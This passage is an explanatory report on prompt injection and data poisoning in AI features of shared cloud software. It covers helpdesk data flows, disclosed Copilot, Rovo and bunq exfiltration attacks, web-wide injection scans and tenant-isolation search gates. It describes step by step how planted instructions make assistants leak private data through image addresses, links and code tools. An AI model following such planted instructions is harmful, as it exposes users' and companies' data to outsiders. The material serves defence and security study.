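# Prompt injection and data poisoning in the AI features of multi-tenant cloud software

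## AI features in shared cloud software and where untrusted content enters

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on software that contains a language model. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the software's vendor or user. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from or searches, so that its later behaviour changes. Both have become a practical concern for business software because vendors have added language models to products that already hold many companies' correspondence and records. An AI feature is any function of such a product that passes content to a language model, from a simple summariser to a program that handles requests by itself.

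Most of these products run as a service, meaning the vendor operates the servers and databases and customers reach them through a browser. A separate copy for every customer would be easy to reason about but expensive to run, so vendors commonly put many customers on the same machines. Engineers call such software multi-tenant, and a tenant is one customer organisation with all its users and data. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, a guide for engineers, describes two basic layouts. Each tenant can have its own data store, or many tenants can share one, in which case every query must carry a tenant identifier that restricts the results. A product can mix the two, and can add a store of general reference material that every tenant may read.

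In a shared store, program code keeps two companies' data apart. *Tenant isolation*, an Amazon Web Services page now kept only for historical reference, explains that a logged-in user whose role permits an action can still reach another company's records unless the software separately checks which tenant the user belongs to and limits access accordingly.

### One request through a helpdesk

In an invented example, a furniture retailer is one of many tenants that rent the same helpdesk product. A shopper writes in to say that a table arrived with a cracked leg, and the message becomes a ticket. When a support worker opens the ticket and clicks a button, the AI feature summarises it, searches past tickets for similar cases and drafts a reply. Zendesk's helpdesk software has a closely similar feature, auto assist, with detailed public documentation.

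The click starts a series of steps, most of which involve no AI. An identity service confirms who the worker is. The application then passes the request and a token carrying the worker's identity to an orchestrator, ordinary program code that decides what to fetch. The orchestrator retrieves the ticket, queries the data stores for related records, and joins everything into one long text called the context. The context is all that the model receives for one request, including the vendor's instructions, the worker's request and the retrieved content. The orchestrator sends it to the model, which returns an answer.

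Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's context before it answers. The model cannot access the database directly, so what it may see is decided before it generates any text. Arceo and Narsing (2026) base their design in *Securing the Agent* on the assumption that a model may leak anything in its context. They also point out that search engines rank documents by relevance, not by whether the user has permission to see them. For example, the best match for a complaint about a cracked table leg may well be in a competitor's tickets.

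Different people write the different parts of the context:

| Part of the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The vendor's standing instructions | The vendor |
| The support worker's request | The support worker |
| Procedures and help articles | The retailer's administrators and writers |
| The ticket | Anyone who knows the retailer's support address |
| Internal notes on the ticket | Staff, who may paste in text from elsewhere |
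| Similar past tickets | Earlier shoppers, and the staff who answered them |
| Pages from connected wikis and websites | Anyone who can edit those pages |
| Results from tools, such as an order record | Other systems, including free text that shoppers typed into them |

Zendesk's *About auto assist* names nearly all of these sources. Zendesk (June 2025) announced that auto assist would start drawing on similar solved tickets when it found no relevant procedure or public help article. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the standard threat model, in which only the top two rows of the table count as trusted. Even the worker's request is doubtful if the worker has pasted something into it.

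The model can also act through tools. A tool is a function that the product's code runs when the model outputs a call to it, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. The code adds the tool's result to the context and calls the model again, and this can repeat many times. An agent is an AI feature that runs in this loop, with the model's output determining the next step. (Helpdesk companies also call their human support staff "agents", but here they are "support workers".) Arceo and Narsing observe that tools often run with the agent's credentials rather than those of the worker who made the request, so a tool may reach records that the worker could not open.

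According to Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, workers review and edit auto assist's suggested replies before sending them. Administrators can approve some actions in advance so that they run automatically. These are typically actions that gather information, such as checking a shipping status, while refunds usually still need a worker's approval. However, workers cannot always see everything they are approving. If a worker approves a suggested macro (a prepared response) with an attachment, the customer receives the attachment even though the worker cannot preview it.

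The assistant's reply remains in the ticket, and the event log records its actions. Once the worker marks the ticket as solved, later searches can draw on it. Some assistants also have persistent memory, meaning notes they store and reuse in later conversations. A vendor may also use tickets for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific data set. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions* distinguishes models that serve a single tenant, models that all tenants share, and shared models that the vendor tunes separately for each tenant. Zendesk trains its own models on customer data as far as the customer allows, but states that the outside language models it connects to never train on that data and keep none of it after answering.

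### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a very similar problem. Programs query them in a language called SQL, and many early web applications built their queries by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL in place of a name could make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the query before it fills in the text, and it treats the text only as a value, so no input can become a command. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the fixes for other old vulnerabilities and conclude that structural changes worked where attempts to recognise hostile input failed.

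The software developer Simon Willison wanted the same fix when he coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted demonstrations against OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wished for a model interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

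A language model breaks all its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely next token from the whole sequence so far. The vendor's instructions and the shopper's complaint therefore enter as the same kind of input. The orchestrator can put markers around the ticket, but in an ordinary model the markers are also tokens, and how much they influence the output depends on training. English lacks the kind of grammar that lets a SQL parser separate code from values, so one reader can take "please confirm by Friday" as a command while another takes it as a fact about an email. The model also cannot ignore the ticket, because a summary has to depend on what the ticket contains.

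In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers who treat prompt injection like SQL injection will pick the wrong defences, because prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He would rather they think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but with a language model, he argues, developers have to plan for the confusion and limit the harm it can do.

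This claim is partly empirical and has had some testing. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no attacker. The model in a simulated email client was told to summarise some messages and not to follow any requests in them. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a confirmation, and the model sent one.

To measure the tendency, they built 9,160 tests, each of which pairs an ordinary task with an unrelated question whose answer contains a telltale word. In one, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the stray question is what to call a group of crows. If "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the question. The researchers run each test twice, with the question among the instructions and then with the question inside the data, and compute a separation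 score:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{tests where the model answers the question only among the instructions}}{\text{tests where the model answers the question among the instructions}}$$

A score of 1 means the model never answered a question placed in the data when it would have answered the same question given as an instruction. All the models tested scored well below 1, and the usual remedies, careful prompting and fine-tuning, either helped little or made the models less useful.

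Those were models from 2024 and earlier, and researchers have since tried to build the separation into the model itself. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed how several small open models represent data tokens internally, so that the same word has a different numerical form in an instruction than in a document. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This is progress, but the separation is still much weaker than in a parameterised query. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that newer models represent the source of a text more according to how it sounds than how the software has labelled it, which suggests why labels alone do so little.

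### What the attacker corrupts, and for how long

In Willison's examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can instead leave instructions in a web page or email, which the application retrieves while handling someone else's request. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection, and it matters more for shared business software than any other form. A shopper who plants instructions in a helpdesk ticket has no account on the helpdesk and never uses the AI feature, because the support worker triggers the attack by opening the ticket.

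A prompt injection influences the model only during the request whose context contains it, although actions taken during that request, such as sending an email, may be irreversible. Poisoning corrupts stored content or the model itself, so its influence can persist across requests. For example, a help-centre article with a false refund policy affects every request that retrieves it until somebody deletes it, even if the article contains no instructions. Poisoned training data changes the model's learned parameters, so deleting the data afterwards does not remove the effect. It can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

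Prompt injection and data poisoning can overlap when an application stores untrusted content. If a ticket with hidden instructions goes into the archive of solved cases, each later search that returns the ticket injects those instructions again. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could persist across sessions if the application copied it into memory. The stored instructions poison the data, and each retrieval is a new injection. The distinction still matters because blocking one bad request doesn't remove the record that caused it.

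### Three boundaries

The helpdesk has three boundaries that an attack, or a plain programming error, can break.

A ticket can contain both text from outsiders and the tenant's own material. Anyone may send the retailer a message, but that does not entitle them to read its records or trigger a refund. Connected web pages and the free text in order records can also contain text from outsiders. If instructions in any of these sources lead the model to put private notes into a reply, the result is exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. Security researchers have disclosed flaws of this general kind in commercial products.

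Inside the retailer, a boundary separates one user from another. The person answering questions about table legs should not see a colleague's sick-leave request, even though both belong to the same tenant. This boundary matters for the search of past tickets, for internal notes and for any memory that several workers share. Products sometimes loosen it on purpose. In Zendesk, administrators choose which groups' restricted articles auto assist may use. Zendesk explains that the feature may then draft replies from those articles for staff and customers outside the groups, although the articles themselves remain restricted.

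Customers of shared software have less power to inspect the boundary between tenants than any other boundary. In the helpdesk request, it depends on the search index, stored conversations and any model that learns from several tenants' data. As a precaution, Zendesk strips identifying information from customer data before training models that other customers could use. The language model that drafts the reply is less of a worry than it may seem. Arceo and Narsing argue that all tenants can safely share one model if each context contains only what the user may see, though they add that this cannot cover anything the model absorbed in training. Tests of the tenant boundary often report a cross-tenant leakage rate, which is the share of test requests by one tenant that return at least one piece of another tenant's data.

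### Measuring attacks and defences

The usual measure of injections is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, under injections aimed at coding agents: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anyone can send a helpdesk a hundred tickets, so the last figure is arguably closer to the real risk, unless the vendor notices the failed attempts. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is a harder and more informative test.

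An attack success rate can also be misleading on its own, because a helpdesk feature that refuses every ticket has a rate of zero. Careful studies therefore also report how many legitimate tasks the system still completes. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL, a defence that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. On a helpdesk with a thousand tickets a day, a gap of that size would leave staff seventy more to handle by hand.

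## How instructions hidden in content cause leaks and unwanted actions

An indirect prompt injection does damage only if four steps succeed in order. First, an outsider puts text where an AI feature can find it. Second, the feature retrieves the text and adds it to the model's context. Third, the model follows the text as an instruction. Fourth, the model's answer or a tool call causes harm, for example by sending data to the attacker's server.

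### From a message to a leak

At the furniture retailer's helpdesk, the first step takes no skill, because anyone can write to the support address. Other products let attackers in through features their designers probably never considered a risk. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a banking app in which the sender of a transfer writes its description and the recipient's assistant later reads it. They advise against passing such fields to the model unless the task needs them. A bank can often follow this advice, since many questions about spending can be answered without the descriptions. A helpdesk can follow it only to a limited extent, because it has to read messages from strangers to do its job.

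When a support worker clicks a button to summarise a ticket, the AI feature is certain to retrieve any instructions hidden in it. An attack through search is less certain because the attacker's text has to match what an employee asks about, though the odds of retrieval can still be decent. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that Microsoft's assistant fetched a single test email in response to questions on various topics. A vendor can stop the attack at this step by excluding outsiders' messages from the search, or by never putting them into the same context as sensitive records. For example, summarising one ticket doesn't require the archive of past tickets, though drafting a reply might.

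The third step is the only one that depends on the model. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these systems don't do exactly the same thing every time, so a model that ignores an instruction in one test may follow it in the next. Vendors lower the odds that a model will follow a malicious instruction by training it to resist and by putting classifiers in front of it to flag suspicious text. But a malicious message may look harmless when a classifier reads it alone. Ravia's test email could pass for ordinary instructions meant for the employee who received it, and the transfer description that Vissers and Van hamme wrote looked much like any other transaction data.

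In the fourth step, the model's compliance leaks data or causes an unwanted action. The most direct leak is a reply sent to the attacker. A less visible method uses images. When a web page includes an image, the browser requests it from an address, and whoever runs the server at that address can log the full text of the request. If the model writes an image address that contains private data, the browser sends that data to the server when it tries to load the image, even if the user clicks nothing. Links can leak data in the same way if the user clicks them, and so can any tool that opens web pages. The product's code can break the chain at this step by refusing to load outside images, restricting the addresses a tool may open, or holding an action until a person approves it.

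The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of four conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{followed})$$

For a helpdesk ticket, the first two factors are close to 1. Ordinary code can reduce the last factor to zero for a particular action, for example by removing the refund tool. Willison wrote in 2025 that nobody knew a fully reliable way to prevent the third step, and nothing in the 2026 disclosures suggests this has changed. Most studies measure only one factor, so their percentages are easy to misread.

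### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An AI feature with all three can leak private data to an attacker. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, because there is then no private data to steal, no untrusted content to carry the attacker's instructions, or no way to send the data out.

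The helpdesk has all three by design. The ticket is untrusted, the internal notes and past tickets are private, and the reply to the shopper can carry data out. A vendor can block images and links, but it can't stop a helpdesk from answering its customers. The main protection against leaks through replies is the support worker who reads the draft before sending it, and this protection weakens as the vendor automates more replies.

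A single connection can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is the official GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. Through it, an agent could read public issues, which anyone can file, and open private code repositories. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes and can carry text from a private repository into public view. It is normal to want a coding assistant to do each of these things. MCP also encourages users to combine tools from different vendors, and no single vendor can then notice that the combination is dangerous.

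The trifecta describes only attacks that steal data. An instruction that leads an agent to issue a refund or delete a record needs untrusted content and a tool that can take that action, but it doesn't need private data or a way to send data out. A product could therefore avoid the trifecta and still be open to unwanted actions.

### Borrowed authority

Access controls do little against these attacks, even when they work perfectly. If an outsider's email leads an assistant to search an employee's mailbox, the assistant runs the search with the employee's permissions. The search passes the permission check because the employee is entitled to read that mailbox, and the check does not establish whose instruction led to the search. The security term for an assistant misused in this way is "confused deputy".

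Ravia compares the problem to one in older software, where a program with few privileges runs a more powerful one to reach files it could not open itself. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. In his view, an email from outside the organisation should not be able to refer to data from inside it. Most access systems cannot express a rule this strict, because they record who may read a document but not which other documents may influence its use.

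The possible loss also depends on whose assistant the injection reaches, because it exposes what that person can read. A finance director's assistant can expose far more than a trainee's. Many companies are careless about internal permissions because they reasonably assume that nobody will look through thousands of shared files, but an assistant can search them in seconds.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025–2026

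Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for companies that use Microsoft's office software. It searches an employee's email, files, calendar and chats to answer questions. It has the longest public series of these flaws of any product.

Willison lists a data-theft attack on Microsoft Copilot as early as August 2024. In June 2025 Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, disclosed another, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker needed no account and only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and produced an image address containing private data. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the conversation so far and any files it had fetched. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim only has to use the product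 normally. Ravia knew of no earlier zero-click attack against a major AI product. The team could also make Copilot leave the email out of its cited sources, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect it.

The email got past all the defences Microsoft had in place. A classifier for injected instructions did not flag it. A filter that removed links to outside sites missed some valid ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so it passed the data on. Willison (2025) noted that Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January, so the fix took up to five months. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.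 Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

A year later, on 15 June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed the attack of the same name (CVE-2026-42824). The attacker skipped the retrieval step by putting the instructions into a link to Microsoft's own site. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot's search page ran the instructions as if the employee had typed them. As before, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an image address containing what it found, and an approved site, Microsoft's search engine Bing, relayed the data to the attacker. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already sent the request.

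The attacker could reach whatever the employee could, including emails, meeting notes and files. Emailed login codes were perhaps the most urgent loss, since many stay valid for several minutes. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft called the flaw critical, although it scored a medium 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale because the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed it on its servers and found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis had already used the same way in for Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in January 2026. The technique also worked on Enterprise Search, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

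On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks. He works at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, so the EchoLeak team was returning to the same product. All three began with an email that the victim never opened. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how each attack got the data out. One used an image address and Bing. Another had Copilot save an Office document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's servers fetched the link while processing the file. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, a closed environment for running small programs, to send data directly to an outside server.

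Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, adds that in the attack through saved files, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the document. An employee watching the screen would have seen no sign of it. He also notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such code environments have no network traffic in or out, so a customer relying on it would have wrongly believed that data could not leave this way.

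| Attack | What the employee did | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked a question that matched the email | Image address, relayed by a Teams service | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link to Microsoft's site | Image address, relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Asked an ordinary question | Program run in the code interpreter | 17 September 2026 |
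| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Asked an ordinary question | Link in a saved document, fetched by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Asked an ordinary question | Image address, relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the slowest fix took about three months or a little more. Cato knew of no affected customers when it published.

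*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious document opens a live channel into an employee's session, letting the attacker send Copilot further requests and read the answers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery from August 2026, which relied partly on manipulated memories.

### Fixing exits one at a time

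Willison observed in 2025 that vendors usually respond to a disclosed attack by blocking the route it used to leak data. The model still follows the planted instructions but can't send out what it finds. The Copilot series is a fair test of this approach, and the results are not encouraging.

Bing is the clearest example. In 2025 Ravia published the list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, and Bing was on it. Microsoft closed the relay through Teams. A year later Varonis got data out through Bing, and Microsoft fixed that too. Within about ten weeks of Varonis' announcement, Cato reported another route through Bing, which didn't need the click that Varonis' route had required. Microsoft fixed this second Bing route five months after the first. Antipov calls the two routes similar, so Microsoft may have repaired one function of Bing and overlooked another.

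Faisal remarks that each ability Copilot gained, such as writing files or running code, became a new way for data to leak. A vendor that blocks these leaks one at a time has to keep up with its own product teams, who have strong reasons to keep adding features. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made".

Still, these repairs are useful. Each one ended a working attack for every customer at once. They also make attacks harder to build. SearchLeak needed three separate weaknesses and would have failed if Microsoft had fixed any of them beforehand. The public record makes the approach look less effective than it is, because researchers rarely publish the attempts that were blocked, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many attempts failed. Automation may change the balance by making weaknesses easier to find. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI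 agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, and attackers can presumably do the same.

In four of the five attacks in the table, a trusted service fetched a web address that the model had composed. Varonis recommends that companies review their lists of approved sites for any that fetch addresses on a user's behalf. It seems possible to go further and bar every component from fetching addresses composed by the model. This rule would cover both the images and the saved documents, but the code interpreter would need a separate barrier. The rule would also have a drawback, because employees want working links and pictures in the documents that Copilot writes for them. Copilot would still follow instructions in a stranger's email just as readily, so attacks that don't need to send data out would still work.

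### Rovo, bunq and Slack

Atlassian's Rovo shows the same weakness. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's business software, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described how hidden instructions could lead Rovo to send tickets and documents to an attacker's website. The data could leave through a tool that opened web pages at addresses the model had composed, without asking for approval.

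In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim uploads a file containing the instructions and then asks Rovo to organise some tickets. PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, although the victim has to find and upload the file. The term would fit better if the instructions arrived in a support ticket or through a connected service, which PromptArmor says is also possible. The attack exposed any data that Rovo could read, including data from connected services.

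The attack worked even if an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting didn't disable the page-opening tool. A user who returned to the conversation later saw only ordinary suggestions about tickets. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number and thanks, but then heard nothing for more than two months despite sending several reminders. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

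The digital bank bunq has more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an assistant that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 sent €0.02 to a test account, with instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked to see recent transactions, the assistant presented a fake request to log in again. Unlike an ordinary phishing email, which comes from a stranger and tends to be vague, this request appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

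bunq had filters for injected instructions, which caught a crude attempt but missed a more careful one. The two companies discussed several remedies, including showing the model fewer untrusted fields and restricting links in its answers, and then confirmed together that bunq's fix worked. Their account, from April 2026, describes a controlled demonstration and mentions no real victims. It is a useful corrective to the idea that a read-only assistant is safe. The assistant moved no money and changed no records. The harm would have come from a customer who believed it.

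Willison lists earlier cases of these attacks, including Amazon Q in January 2024, GitHub Copilot Chat in June 2024 and the workplace chat service Slack in August 2024. He says vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly.

EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and the Rovo attack all cross the boundary between an outsider and one tenant's data. The bunq attack crosses a similar boundary, between anyone who can send a transfer and a customer's private session, although bunq's customers are individuals, not tenant organisations. An employee could presumably have used the same methods against a colleague with wider access, which would cross the boundary between users. None of these attacks gave one tenant access to another tenant's records, because the assistant acts with the victim's permissions, which don't extend beyond the victim's organisation.

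### How often attackers try

All the cases above are demonstrations by researchers. To find out whether criminals do the same, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers looked for phrases common in prompt injections, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it.

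Many of the real prompt injections were harmless too. Some website owners had hidden jokes that would change an assistant's tone, while others wanted AI summaries to include extra context or AI agents to stay away. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and these were crude. It also found commands to delete files on the user's machine, but thought they were unlikely to succeed. It did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

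Malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so if the starting number was small, as Google's description suggests, the absolute increase was small too. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate much of their work.

The security company Forcepoint ran a separate search at about the same time. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two searches. Forcepoint found attempts at payment fraud aimed at agents that can spend money, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. It also found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

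A larger academic study also suggests that injection attempts are numerous but mostly amateurish. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, for 3,963 known phrases. They validated the 31,206 matches and found 15,387 real injections on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in a hundred thousand. People copy heavily from each other, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. About 70% are in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

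More than half of the instances, 8,894, are meant to disrupt whatever AI system reads the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 1,521 are meant to manipulate reputations, for example by telling the AI to write a positive review. A large share are defensive, with 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to expose visitors that are secretly AI programs. (Some instances have several purposes.) Only 13, on ten hosts, are meant to extract data. These mainly target customer-support agents, which makes sense because such agents often have access to customer records and internal systems.

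The researchers then ran 5,200 tests to see whether models obeyed the hidden instructions, using 13 models and four ways of presenting a web page. Compliance was highest, at up to 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, so that the model could tell a hidden comment from a paragraph, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This result is directly useful to vendors because software often strips the structure from a page or email to save space, which removes evidence about where the words came from.

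Even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk if the attacker can keep trying. A serious attacker would also vary the message and start from something better than the copied templates in the study.

### What the scans cannot see

The scans count how often people place instructions on public pages, and the 5,200 tests measure how often a model follows them once they are in its context. Neither measures how often a business product retrieves such text or whether harm would result.

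Scans of the public web also miss the attacks that matter most to business software, because these arrive in private content. EchoLeak and ReLeak arrived by email, and the bunq attack arrived in a payment description. Support tickets, shared documents and chat messages are equally private. Google's scan left out even most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login. Only the vendors and their customers could count injections in private content, and none of the disclosures above includes such a count.

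The search method also limits what the scans can find. Both Google and Khodayari and colleagues began with known phrases, which is the only practical way to search a billion pages, but a careful attacker avoids those phrases. Ravia's email never mentioned AI, so a phrase search would almost certainly have missed it. The scans therefore give a fair account of crude injections on public pages but provide very little evidence about skilled ones anywhere.

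Reports that nobody exploited a flaw also deserve scrutiny. Microsoft, which runs the servers and can examine its logs, said nobody had exploited EchoLeak or SearchLeak. For ReLeak, Cato could say only that it knew of no victims. Victims may not know they were attacked, because EchoLeak could hide its source and the Rovo attack left no trace in the conversation. The absence of known cases is evidence against widespread abuse, which somebody would probably have noticed by now, but it is much weaker evidence against a few careful thefts.

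Most of the case reports also come from companies that sell protection. Ravia's post ends by recommending his company's guardrail, and Vissers and Van hamme recommend runtime monitoring, which their company offers. Forcepoint and Varonis sell protection too. These companies have a reason to choose dramatic demonstrations and describe them in dramatic terms, such as "the first zero-click AI vulnerability". Still, the affected companies' responses support most of the reports. Microsoft issued its own advisories for EchoLeak and SearchLeak and changed its servers in response to all five attacks in the table, and bunq helped check its fix. The Rovo report has the least support, because the only public account is PromptArmor's and Atlassian's only recorded response is a case number and a thank-you.

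## Keeping one customer's data out of another customer's answers

The attacks described so far all stayed within one tenant's data. Keeping tenants' data separate depends on ordinary code that checks permissions before any text reaches the model's context. Search handles more stored data than any other part of an AI feature, and a search engine does not check permissions unless a developer adds that step.

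### Relevance and permission

To search by meaning, software cuts documents into short passages called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. When a support worker searches, the software converts the query the same way, and the database returns the chunks whose numbers are closest. Keyword search compares words instead, but neither method takes account of who owns the chunk.

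Keeping customers' data separate matters a great deal on a shared helpdesk, where companies in the same trade write about the same things. Improving the search engine doesn't help, because a better engine is also better at finding a competitor's tickets.

Arceo and Narsing write the requirement for secure retrieval as a set of documents that meet two conditions:

$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u,d) = \text{permit} \,\}$$

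Here $D$ is everything in the shared store, $q$ is the query, $u$ is the user, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance, and $P$ is the access policy. The policy may only compare the user's tenant with the document's owner, or it may also use roles, teams and projects. The search must leave out any document the policy does not permit the user to see, however relevant it is.

The researchers tested this condition in May 2026 with three invented tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work. Each tenant had 100 documents, and the topics deliberately overlapped. They ran 300 ordinary queries, 300 probes in which a user of one tenant asked for another's documents, and 90 probes that contained injected instructions. The attacker in this test was a malicious tenant who typed the instructions into a query, not an outsider who hid them in a document.

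Without the permission check, or gate, 98–100% of the cross-tenant probes returned at least one chunk that belonged to another tenant. With the gate, none did. The high rate without it is unsurprising, since the probes asked for other tenants' documents and nothing prevented the search from returning them. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, where different tenants' documents closely resembled each other, search without the gate leaked on 52% of queries. Adding the gate in that test also raised the share of relevant chunks in the top five from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' chunks no longer took up places.

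The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones. Without the gate, 72 of 90 (80%) succeeded when the agent's loop ran on the user's side and 56 of 90 (62%) when it ran on the server. Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to normal relevance search, so the injected instructions apparently contributed little and may even have made the queries match the documents less closely. With the gate, all 90 failed in both arrangements, because the policy depends on the user's identity, not on the wording of the query.

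The gate makes the same decision every time for the same user and document, so its reliability depends on whether the code and the labels are correct, and a thousand more probes of the same kind would add little evidence. For a defence whose decisions vary by chance, ninety failed probes in a row would not prove much, since a true leak rate of 3% could produce the same result.

The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Confirming the user's identity took 14 milliseconds, finding the right store took about 5, and applying the policy took less than one. The model then needed three to seven seconds to answer, so no user would notice the delay.

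Running the agent's loop on the server added about three seconds per request in tests where users saw nothing until the answer was complete, and it roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at high load. Arceo and Narsing still recommend it for tenants who don't trust each other. A gate that runs on the customer's side also stopped every leak in their tests, but a customer who controls that software can call the search without the gate.

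### Filtering during the search

A vendor can apply the policy after the search or during it. The two are equally secure, but filtering afterwards can make the search nearly useless. Arceo and Narsing tested this with a database that could not filter while searching. To deliver five chunks, the software fetched 25 and discarded those that belonged to other tenants. They measured what share of the chunks that a user should have received were actually returned, which is called recall.

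| Chunks in the shared store | Recall when filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Recall falls in proportion to the size of the store, and simple arithmetic shows why something like this has to happen. Suppose that the furniture retailer owns one in a hundred of the chunks that match a query about equally well. The search fetches the 25 closest chunks, and the number of them that belong to the retailer is on average

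$$25 \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.25$$

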